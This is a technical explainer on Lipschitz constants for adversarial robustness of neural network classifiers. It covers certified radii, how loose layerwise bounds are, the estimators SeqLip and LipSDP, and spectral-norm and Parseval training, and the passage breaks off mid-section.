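# Global Lipschitz constraints and local sensitivity penalties in robust training

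## Sensitivity at a point, in a ball and over the whole input space

Robust training means fitting a classifier so that small changes to an input do not change the class it predicts. The subject grew out of a weakness that two research groups found independently in the early 2010s. As Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity, Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could evade a classifier at test time by solving a minimisation problem to find the right disturbance. Christian Szegedy's group found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the disturbed inputs adversarial examples.

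Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define an input x′ as an adversarial example to x if it lies within a stated distance of x, a human would put both in the same class, and the classifier gets x right and x′ wrong. In their illustration, a network correctly classifies a picture of a panda but labels it a wombat after almost invisible noise is added.

Two norms are commonly used to measure the distance in "within a stated distance". The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single value. The two can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by one step of the 8-bit scale,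 1/255, gives a perturbation of size 0.004 in ℓ∞ and 0.217 in ℓ2.

High dimension makes such shifts dangerous. For example, a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves every input by the same tiny amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by that amount times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With thousands of inputs, that sum can be large even when every weight is small.

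The perturbation ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, measured in the ℓ2 norm unless stated otherwise. The best-known defence, adversarial training, searches the ball around each training example for the input with the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. The search only approximates the worst case, so the resulting model may be hard to fool without any proof that it is.

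### Four measures of sensitivity

A proof needs a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. F(x) is the vector of scores, one per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Four quantities describe how sensitive F is, and they differ in how much of the input space they cover.

The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input values at x. Its spectral norm ‖J(x)‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This factor is the sensitivity at x for an infinitesimally small step.

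The local Lipschitz constant at x is the smallest L such that ‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ L·‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v in the ball around x. The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this inequality holds for every pair of inputs in the whole input space. It is finite for any feed-forward network built from standard layers, but not for the dot-product attention used in transformers.

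The layerwise bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, is a computable substitute for the global constant. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. For ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1.

The four always stand in the same order:

‖J(x)‖ ≤ local constant around x ≤ global constant ≤ layerwise bound

The left-hand inequality follows from a standard lemma: on a convex set, a function's Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm in the set. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) states the lemma for functions with a single output, and it also holds for several outputs with the Jacobian's spectral norm in place of the gradient norm. A ball is convex and contains x, so the norm at x cannot exceed the maximum over the ball. For a ReLU network,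 which has kinks where no derivative exists, the maximum is taken over the points where one does. The middle inequality holds because the ball is part of the whole space. The layerwise bound holds because if one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁·L₂.

All three inequalities can be strict at once, even in a network with one input and two hidden units:

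f(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 4·ReLU(−x − 1)

At x = 0 both hidden units output zero and the function is flat. Just to the right, beyond 0.1, the slope is 3. Far to the left, below −1, the slope has magnitude 4, the largest anywhere. The weights into the hidden layer are (1, −1), with spectral norm √2, and the weights out of it are (3, 4), with norm 5, so the layerwise bound is 5√2, about 7.07. The slope never reaches this bound because both norms treat the two hidden units as active together, while at every input at least one of them is inactive.

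| Quantity | Inputs it covers | Value in the example | Training methods that act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | The point x = 0 | 0 | Local penalties |
| Local Lipschitz constant | Everything within 0.2 of x = 0 | 3 | Adversarial training, indirectly |
| Global Lipschitz constant | Every pair of inputs | 4 | Global constraints, by way of the layerwise bound |
| Layerwise bound | Every pair of inputs | 7.07 | Weight penalties and 1-Lipschitz layers |

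The last column matters most for anyone choosing a method. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), describes methods that work on the weights as simple and scalable, but notes that they typically control an upper bound built from layer norms and leave the network's exact constant unknown. It describes gradient penalties as acting more directly on how the output responds to the input, but they are often local, and the repeated differentiation takes a lot of computation. Adversarial training is an intermediate case. Wu and colleagues show that the extra loss an attacker can cause inside the ball is at most ε times the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, which ties adversarial training to the ball without giving it direct control of the constant.

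Global constraints are attractive because limiting the layerwise bound also limits every quantity to its left in the ordering. A low Jacobian norm does not limit the quantities to its right. In the example, a penalty at x = 0 is already zero, though the function starts to climb 0.1 units away. However, a local penalty measures the real function at real data, where the layerwise bound may be many times too large, and it leaves the function free to be steep where there are no data.

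### From a margin to a certified radius

A Lipschitz constant limits changes in the scores. To turn it into a statement about the predicted class, one more number is needed, the margin M: the score of the top class minus the score of the runner-up. (The scores here are the raw outputs, before any softmax step converts them into probabilities.)

Take an input x with top class y, and let j be any other class. A perturbation δ changes the score of y by some amount a and the score of j by some amount b. The Lipschitz condition limits the change in the whole score vector, so

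a² + b² ≤ L²·‖δ‖²

The gap between the two classes shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. For a fixed value of a² + b² that sum is greatest when the two changes are equal in size, with the top score falling exactly as much as the rival rises, and it then equals √2 times the root of a² + b². So the gap shrinks by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. It was at least M to begin with, and class y therefore stays on top whenever

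‖δ‖ < M / (√2·L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. L can be any valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, including the layerwise bound, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius. A local constant also works, but the radius cannot extend past the ball where that constant holds. The Jacobian norm at x does not work. In the one-input example, it is zero even though the function rises nearby, so dividing by it would certify an infinite radius.

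The factor √2 applies to the ℓ2 norm. For a general ℓp norm, with L measured in that norm for both inputs and outputs, Luo and colleagues derive the factor 2^(1−1/p), which is 2 for ℓ∞. An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ perturbations, but only within a smaller radius, because a change of size r in each of d values has ℓ2 length r·√d. Tsuzuku and colleagues reported a median certified ℓ2 radius of 1.02 for one of their networks, which is equivalent to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036 on images of 28 by 28 pixels.

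Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has a margin of 0.5 on some image. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. Researchers usually report certified results on the CIFAR-10 test set at a radius of 36/255, about 0.141, so this image counts as certified. (A perturbation of size 36/255 could change one pixel value by 36 steps of the 8-bit scale, or 1,296 values by one step each.) Now suppose the best available bound on the constant is 100. The radius falls to 0.0035, which is less than 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can undergo. The certificate is still true, but it covers no altered 8-bit image. To reach 36/255 with a bound of 100, the classifier would need a margin of about 20, compared with 0.2 if the constant is 1.

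Neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant means much without the other. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies both of them by ten, but leaves the predictions and the certified radius unchanged. For this reason, designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks usually fix the constant at 1 and work on increasing the margins. Brau and colleagues point out that a 1-Lipschitz network with margins near zero can be certified, but only for radii too small to be useful.

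The opposite mistake is to trust a large margin when the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown. The tutorial illustrates this with a figure drawn to scale around a single CIFAR-10 image. A ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image classifier, has a margin of 10.2 on the image. Brau and colleagues move in the direction in which the margin drops fastest and reach the decision boundary after a distance of about 0.07, half the usual test radius. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ResNet therefore has thirty times the margin but is less robust on this image. By the same formula, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100 for a margin of 10.2 to vanish within 0.07. One image cannot establish how typical these distances are, but it does show that a confident prediction is not necessarily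 stable.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and usually an underestimate even when L is exact. It equals the true distance only if the margin falls at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the boundary. Most functions change more slowly than this along most of the path, but the certificate is computed from the maximum rate.

### Certified and empirical accuracy

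A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, a large certified radius guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every picture within that radius. A function that returns the same class for every input is perfectly stable, even if it is usually wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts a test input only if the classifier classifies it correctly and the certificate covers the whole perturbation ball of the chosen radius.

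Empirical robust accuracy comes from the other direction. The evaluator runs attacks, meaning search algorithms that look for an adversarial example inside the ball, and counts the inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. A failed search does not prove that there was nothing to find. The true robust accuracy, which for a large network nobody can normally compute, lies between the two:

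certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

The gap between proved and measured robustness can be wide. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and could certify a radius of 0.029 for more than half of the test images. Under an attack with perturbations of size 0.2, about seven times that radius, the network still classified 86.9% of the images correctly. Part of the gap may come from a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant and part from a weak attack (theirs ran 100 iterations with no random restarts), and the two figures alone are not enough to separate these causes. Brau and colleagues describe the gap as having narrowed over the past decade.

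Someone building a robust classifier has to choose which of the four quantities to control, find a training method that enforces the choice, accept some loss of accuracy and extra computation, and check what the finished model achieved. The choice is difficult because the most informative quantities are not the easiest to compute. Automatic differentiation gives the Jacobian norm at a point, and multiplying a few matrix norms together gives the layerwise bound. The local constant bears most directly on whether a prediction stays the same throughout its ball, but Luo and colleagues note that methods for computing it exactly are limited to small networks.

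## Bounding a network layer by layer, and how loose the bound is

Exact Lipschitz constants are infeasible to compute for large networks, so most work on Lipschitz-bounded classifiers relies on the layerwise bound. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used this approach in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". They treated a network as a chain of operators and bounded how much each could magnify a perturbation.

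Calculating the bound means finding each layer's constant and then combining the constants. They multiply along a chain of layers and add where the network sums the outputs of two branches.

### Dense layers

The constant of a dense layer Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, whatever the offset b. The usual way to find it is power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv, then multiply the result by the transpose of W to get a new v.
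3. Divide v by its length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the length of Wv.

Each round turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. For the matrix diag(2, ½), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, a starting vector with equal coordinates gives an estimate of 1.458. One round raises it to 1.996 and a second to 1.99999. The estimate approaches the true value of 2 from below because W cannot stretch a vector of length 1 beyond the spectral norm. An estimate that is too low invalidates any certificate that depends on it.

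Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm ‖W‖ from above. It replaces W by G = WᵀW, then repeatedly replaces G by GᵀG. Each round squares the spectral norm, so after t rounds it equals ‖W‖ raised to the power 2^t. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm, so its 2^t-th root is an upper bound on ‖W‖. For diag(2, ½), whose spectral norm is 2, the bound is 2.06 before the first round, 2.002 after one round and 2.000004 after two. For a matrix of rank 64, the Frobenius norm is at most 8 times the spectral norm, so six rounds give a bound at most 3.3% too high.

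### Convolutions

A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix is very large. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 image, the matrix is 65,536 by 65,536.

One shortcut reshapes the kernel into a small matrix with a row for each output channel and takes its spectral norm R. For a 3 by 3 kernel and 64 input channels, that matrix has 576 columns. R is the most the layer can stretch a single patch of the image into a single output position. But patches overlap, and with a k by k kernel each pixel belongs to as many as k² of them, so the layer's true constant can lie anywhere between R and k·R. For example, a 3 by 3 blur whose nine weights are all 1/9 has an R of 1/3. If the image's edges wrap around, the blur leaves a uniform image unchanged, so its constant is 1. For ten such layers, the product of the R values would be too small by a factor of 59,049. Multiplying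 each R by k restores a valid bound, but one that is somewhat loose for other kernels.

Power iteration also works without writing out the matrix. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) noted in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that for a layer f(x) = Wx + b, the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² is WᵀWx, the product that power iteration uses at each step. Any deep-learning library can compute this gradient automatically, as easily for a convolution as for a dense layer.

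The Fourier method is exact when the image wraps around at its edges. As Brau and colleagues explain, the discrete Fourier transform turns the convolution into a separate small matrix multiplication at each frequency. The example above has 1,024 frequencies, each with a 64 by 64 matrix. The transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the 1,024 matrices. Gram iteration can bound each of these norms from above.

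Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping them around. This is equivalent to adding a border of zeros to the image, applying a wrap-around convolution to the larger image and cropping the result. Neither adding the border nor cropping increases the distance between two images, so the Fourier value for the padded size is an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant.

### Activations, batch normalization and residual blocks

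Max-pooling, like ReLU, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, provided its windows do not overlap. Scaman and Virmaux also listed 1 for the sigmoid, but Luo and colleagues show that its constant is ¼. A bound calculated with 1 is still valid, but each sigmoid layer makes it four times larger than necessary.

At test time, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a fixed number, the learned scale divided by the channel's stored standard deviation. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these multipliers in absolute value. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a learned scale of 1 gives a factor of 20, even if the preceding convolution barely uses that channel. Merging the convolution and batch normalization into one linear map before taking the norm removes some of this looseness.

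A residual block computes x + g(x), adding its input to the output of a branch g. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) use the triangle inequality to bound the block's Lipschitz constant by 1 plus the constant of g. These bounds multiply across blocks, so the total grows quickly with depth. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has 16 such blocks. Even if every branch and every shortcut had constant 1, the bound for the blocks alone would be 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The bound also doesn't account for cancellation. If a branch computes −x, the block outputs zero everywhere and its true constant is 0, but the bound is 2.

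### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, takes a list of vectors called tokens and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from applying a softmax to dot products between tokens. Changing one token therefore changes both the weights and the values being averaged, and the effect on the weights grows with the size of the other tokens.

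Three tokens of one number each are enough to show that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The tokens are t, a and −a, with a positive, and all the learned weights are 1. When t = 0, every dot product with the first token is zero, so its three attention weights are all ⅓ and its output, the weighted average of the tokens, is 0. As t rises slightly from 0, attention shifts from −a to a, and the output rises at a rate of (2a² + 1)/3. This slope is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

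The slope of attention is bounded when its inputs are bounded. Transformers usually limit the size of each token by normalizing it before attention, but Brau and colleagues point out that the gain of the normalization step grows without bound as the variance within a token approaches zero.

They also describe several redesigns. Replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, a transformer rebuilt from Lipschitz-continuous parts, uses a scaled cosine similarity instead. As of 2026, they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

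### A bound of a million on a function that stretches nothing

A network with two layers, whose matrices are diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2) with a ReLU between them, has a layerwise bound of 4 because each matrix has spectral norm 2. But the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the second layer reverses both changes. The network therefore computes (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)), which has Lipschitz constant 1. Ten such pairs in a row compute the same function, but their layerwise bound is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576.

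The bound is loose in this example because the direction that one layer stretches most is not the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux analysed how much this misalignment can loosen the bound. The product of norms is exact only if each activation layer carries the top output direction of one matrix onto the top input direction of the next. For two random directions in a high-dimensional space, even the most favourable choice of active units achieves an overlap of only about 1/π. If each matrix has one dominant singular value and the directions are random, the bound is too large by a factor of about π per activation layer. With five linear layers, and so four activation layers, the total factor is about 100.

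ReLUs also make the bound looser because they switch units off. In the previous section's one-input network, for example, the two hidden units are never active together.

The bound can also be loose because of how the weights are scaled. ReLU(c·z) equals c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit by c and dividing all the weights out of it by c leaves the function unchanged, but it can change the bound. In the two-layer example, halving the weights into the first unit and doubling the weights out of it, with the reverse for the second unit, turns both matrices into the identity and lowers the bound from 4 to 1. Starting again from the original weights, multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 raises the bound to 400. Rescaling can give this same function any bound from 1 upwards.

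### How loose the bound is on trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The constant of such a network is the largest spectral norm of W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks which hidden units are on. With 100 hidden units, there are more than 10³⁰ on/off patterns to consider. In their proof, they chose weights for which every pattern can occur and finding the largest norm means maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, a problem already known to be hard.

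With only two inputs, however, a fine grid over the plane gives a very good approximation. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on 15,000 points from a smooth random surface, and compared the bound with the steepest slope on the grid. The bound was 5 times too large with four layers and about 1,100 times too large with ten, an average factor of roughly 2.5 for each extra layer. They also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A grid was impossible there, so they looked for steep points by simulated annealing, a randomised search that had underestimated the steepest slope in the two-input tests.

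Khromov and Singh tested a shallower case, a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units trained on 45 points in the plane. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 in a search over a million points in the surrounding square. The layerwise bound was 389.1.

For large image classifiers, a computed bound can be compared only with the largest ratio of output change to input change found in a sample. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) makes this comparison for two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For AlexNet, the bound was 2,510 and the largest sampled ratio was 0.0073. The gap was far greater for GoogleNet, which is deeper.

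| Network | Measured by | Layerwise bound | Largest sensitivity found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 3 linear layers | Khromov and Singh | 389 | 144 | 2.7 |
| Two inputs, 4 layers | Scaman and Virmaux | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | Scaman and Virmaux | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,100 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | Scaman and Virmaux | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | Scaman and Virmaux | 4.5 million | 108 | 42,000 |
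| GoogleNet | *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* | 9.67 × 10¹² | 0.048 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

Khromov and Singh found the largest gap, in ResNet50. They trained three copies on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and computed the Jacobian norm at 200,000 training images. The layerwise bound exceeded the largest norm they found by about 40 orders of magnitude. Before training, the bound was already on the order of 10²⁷. Their fitted trends imply that between epochs 60 and 90 the bound grew by a factor of about 19 and the largest Jacobian norm by a factor of only about 1.2, though the fit is based on few checkpoints. For the smaller ResNet18, the largest norm over all of ImageNet was about 280, according to their figures.

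These ratios overstate the looseness to an unknown degree, because a maximum over samples is only a lower bound on the true constant, and the function could be much steeper at inputs that were not sampled. Measuring the ratio of output change to input change between pairs of inputs gives an even weaker lower bound. On one small network, Khromov and Singh found a largest pairwise ratio of 8.8, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. But the experiments on networks with two inputs searched the whole region of interest, and they show the same growth with depth. Unexplored steep regions are therefore unlikely to account for most of a gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

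For the same reason, a large layerwise bound allows a network to be fragile but is poor evidence that it is. Szegedy and colleagues found large bounds and adversarial examples in the same networks, but only the adversarial examples showed that the networks were fragile. On AlexNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an average distortion of 0.0065 was enough to cause misclassification. Small norms rule out such behaviour.

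### Tighter estimates and their cost

Scaman and Virmaux proposed SeqLip, which tightens the layerwise bound by accounting for some of the misalignment between layers. It factors each weight matrix into its singular values and directions, then gives the square roots of each inner layer's singular values to both neighbouring activation layers. For each activation layer separately, it finds the on-off pattern that gives the largest norm, and it multiplies these norms to get the bound. In the example of ten diagonal pairs, SeqLip gives 2, compared with a layerwise bound of a million and a true constant of 1.

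Trained networks benefit less. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, SeqLip lowered the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, still 144 times the true constant. On AlexNet it lowered the bound from 36 million to 5.5 million. These figures are not comparable with the AlexNet figure in the 2018 comparison above, because Scaman and Virmaux used a different bounding method. Trying every pattern is feasible only up to about 20 units per layer. Beyond that they used gradient ascent, and for the largest layers they kept only the top 200 singular values. Both shortcuts can produce a value that is too low, so the 5.5 million is an estimate and could not support a certificate.

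LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), treats the layers jointly. It uses one fact about ReLU: between any two inputs, its average slope lies between 0 and 1. If a hidden unit's input changes by Δz and its output by Δa, then

Δa·(Δz − Δa) ≥ 0

Give each unit's inequality a non-negative weight λ and add them up. For one hidden layer, let Λ be the diagonal matrix of these weights. If the matrix

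[ γI, −W₁ᵀΛ ; −ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂ ]

has no negative eigenvalues, then the network's constant is at most √γ. Finding the weights that make γ as small as possible is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle in polynomial time.

For the diagonal pair, weights λ of ¼ and 4 give a Lipschitz bound of 1, which is exact. Rescaling a hidden unit no longer changes the bound, because its λ can be adjusted to compensate. A version that takes less computation uses a single λ for the whole layer and gives 2.125, between the exact value of 1 and the layerwise bound of 4.

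LipSDP also finds the exact constant, 4, for the one-input network in the previous section. Changing the sign of one outgoing weight makes the function 3·ReLU(x − 0.1) − 4·ReLU(−x − 1). The steepest slope is still 4, but LipSDP now gives 7. The matrix contains the weights but not the offsets, so it doesn't exclude the impossible case in which x is both above 0.1 and below −1.

The main obstacle is the size of the matrix, which needs a row for every input, hidden unit and output. The convolution described earlier has 65,536 outputs in a single layer. Fazlyab and colleagues suggested cutting a deep network into short pieces, bounding each piece in parallel and multiplying the bounds, but multiplying them brings back the misalignment problem at every cut.

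Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split LipSDP's one large constraint into an equivalent collection of smaller ones without losing accuracy. This works because only neighbouring layers share non-zero entries in LipSDP's matrix, and the advantage grows with depth. Other successors rewrite the problem to suit simple gradient-type iterations. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the LipSDP family as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

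### Training under the bound

Even a better estimate would not give an ordinary network a large certified radius. With the SeqLip value for AlexNet and a margin of 10, the radius is about one millionth. This is partly because the estimate is loose, but the ResNet-56 in the previous section reached its decision boundary after a distance of only 0.07, and no certificate can extend past the boundary. Brau and colleagues note that ordinary training does not push the boundary away from the data.

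Training under the bound changes both the network and how tight the bound is. If the loss penalizes each layer's spectral norm, the weights diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2) incur a larger penalty than two identity matrices, which compute the same function. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the identities, where the bound is exact. A hard limit has a similar effect. If each layer's spectral norm is capped at 1 and the loss rewards large margins, training favors aligned layers, where the directions one layer stretches most are not shrunk by the next. Orthogonal layers remove this misalignment because they stretch all directions equally.

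So a layerwise bound can be nearly tight on a network trained under it, even if it is useless on a network trained without it, and the 40 orders of magnitude on ResNet50 are not a reason to avoid building a classifier around such a bound. The tightness depends on the network and can be checked, because the true constant lies between the largest Jacobian norm found at any input and the layerwise bound. If a network with a bound of 1 has a Jacobian norm of 0.9 at one input, the bound is at most about 11% too large.

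## Spectral-norm penalties and Parseval training

In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) trace the idea of penalising each layer's spectral norm to Szegedy and colleagues, who gave no algorithm or experiment for it. Two algorithms followed in 2017: one penalises each layer's largest singular value, and the other, Cisse and colleagues' Parseval training, pulls all the singular values towards 1. Both produce a smaller layerwise Lipschitz bound than ordinary training, but neither guarantees a particular value for it.

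### Penalising the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, train the network to minimise

average loss on the training examples + (λ/2)·[σ₁(W₁)² + … + σ₁(W_L)²]

where σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of W, L is the number of layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 0.01.

If the largest singular value σ₁ of W is strictly larger than the next one, the gradient of σ₁²/2 with respect to W is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. Here v₁ is the unit vector in the input direction that W stretches most, and u₁ is the unit vector in the output direction W sends it to. Subtracting a small multiple of this gradient from W lowers σ₁ and leaves the other singular values unchanged. Weight decay, however, penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of all the squared singular values. It therefore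 shrinks every direction by the same factor, and Yoshida and Miyato argue that this may make the layer lose useful information about its input.

Yoshida and Miyato compute σ₁, u₁ and v₁ by power iteration. Because the weights change little between updates, they start from the previous update's vector and run only one iteration per update, which they found to be enough. For a convolution, they penalise the spectral norm of the kernel reshaped into a matrix, which can be smaller than the layer's true Lipschitz constant by a factor of up to the kernel width.

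The norm settles where the penalty balances the classification loss. If raising σ₁ lowers the classification loss at a rate g and raises the penalty at a rate λσ₁, training stops moving the norm at σ₁ = g/λ. With λ = 0.01, a layer with g = 0.02 settles at a norm of 2, and a layer with g = 0.005 settles at 0.5. The value of g is unknown in advance and differs between layers. It also tends to stay positive, because cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, always falls a little further when the scores of correctly classified examples grow. Small excesses above 1 multiply across layers, so ten layers, each with a norm of 1.5, have a layerwise bound of 58.

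Yoshida and Miyato wanted their spectral-norm penalty to improve accuracy on new data, not to protect against attackers. They tested three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and STL-10, another small image set. With 4,096 examples per update, the penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four of their settings. In one of these, a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 reached 69.7% with the penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with no penalty. With 64 examples per update, weight decay did slightly better in two of the four settings.

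Yoshida and Miyato never measured accuracy under attack. The closest they came was tracking the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. As the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test accuracy widened, and the gradient norm rose at the test images but fell at the training images. Some of that fall is little evidence about the network's Jacobian, since the loss flattens out on any example that the network classifies with high confidence. Still, the result gave them a reason to penalise the weights, which affect sensitivity everywhere, rather than the gradient at the training images.

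### Dividing by the norm, or capping it

A more direct approach is to rescale the matrix. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced spectral normalization, in which the layer uses W/σ₁(W) in place of W. The aim was to stabilise the training of image generators by stabilising the discriminator, the network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. If σ₁ is exact, the layer's norm is 1 throughout training. The resulting bound holds over the whole input space, although the network's actual sensitivity can still vary greatly between regions.

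Henry Gouk and colleagues proposed a looser rule in 2018. After each gradient step, they replace W by W/max(1, σ₁/β), where β is a chosen cap. This leaves a matrix unchanged if its norm is already below β, whereas spectral normalization would rescale its norm to 1. The table shows what each rule does to a layer with singular values 2 and ½.

| Rule | Effect on the singular values 2 and ½ | What it holds the norm to |
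|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Both shrink by the same factor at each step | No fixed value |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 2 shrinks, ½ stays | No fixed value |
| Spectral normalization | They become 1 and ¼ | 1 |
| Cap with β = 1 | They become 1 and ¼ | At most 1 |

Dividing the matrix corrects its spectral norm, but it also halves the smaller singular value, which did not need to be reduced. In a deep network, directions that every layer shrinks this way soon carry almost no signal.

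The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of σ₁. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so the rescaled layer's norm can end up slightly above its target. The error is far larger if a convolution is divided by the norm of its reshaped kernel instead of the norm of the full convolution. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, report that Miyato and colleagues use the kernel norm, although Brau and colleagues describe the same method as using the norm of the full convolution. Farnia and colleagues trained a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 both ways, with a target norm of 1.6. When they normalized the kernels, the two convolutional layers had true norms of 7.72 and 7.45. Together, these layers could stretch a perturbation by a factor of up to 57.5, where the target allowed 2.56.

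To fix this, they run power iteration on the convolution itself, as Scaman and Virmaux did, but use the library's transposed convolution instead of a gradient. This works for any stride and padding. Like Yoshida and Miyato, they run one iteration per training update, starting from the vector the previous iteration produced.

### Spectral normalization with adversarial training

Farnia and colleagues used the cap to address adversarial training's poor generalization. Their AlexNet, trained against a 15-step attack, withstood that attack on 99% of the training images but only 50% of the test images. Each step of the attack moves the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then pulls it back into the perturbation ball if it has left. The ball's ℓ2 radius was 5% of the average length of an input.

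A proof for networks with smooth activation functions shows that the error on new data under adversarial attacks exceeds the error on the training data by at most a term that grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms, so lower norms give a better guarantee. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, but in the accompanying experiments networks with ReLU and with a smooth alternative behaved alike.

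With the cap, the AlexNet's accuracy under attack fell to 92% on the training images and rose to 62% on the test images. Farnia and colleagues tried 32 combinations of dataset, network and adversarial training method. Test accuracy under attack rose in 27 and stayed the same, to two decimal places, in the other five. Most of the unchanged results came from MNIST, where there was little room to improve.

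Some of the benefit would come from almost any regularization. The AlexNet's accuracy under attack on the 500 validation images was 48% with no regularization, 52% with dropout (which switches off random units during training), 54% with batch normalization and 55% with weight decay. Normalizing the kernels, which constrains the wrong norm, also gave 55%, while capping the true norm of each convolution gave 60%. The cap added 24% to the AlexNet's ordinary training time but only 5% to the time for training against the 15-step attack, because the attack takes much longer to compute than the cap.

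Farnia and colleagues chose β by validation accuracy and did not report certified accuracy, though they could have computed certificates in principle. A chain of five layers with a cap of 1.6 has a layerwise bound of 10.5, and certifying a radius of 36/255 under that bound requires a margin of about 2.1. It is unknown whether their networks had such margins. The experiments support using the cap alongside adversarial training, which worked better than the cap when Farnia and colleagues used each alone.

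### The Parseval step

Cisse and colleagues control all the singular values together. For each hidden layer they use the penalty

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²

which is zero when every singular value is 1. (If W has fewer rows than columns, WᵀW cannot equal the identity, but WWᵀ can, and the update below is the same.) The name comes from Parseval tight frames, a generalization of orthogonal matrices to matrices that are not square.

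Minimising this penalty fully after every weight update would take too long, so they take a single step. After each ordinary gradient update, they replace W by

(1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The step changes the singular values and leaves the directions alone. A singular value s becomes (1 + β)s − βs³. Starting from 0.8 with β = 0.5, it becomes

1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.944

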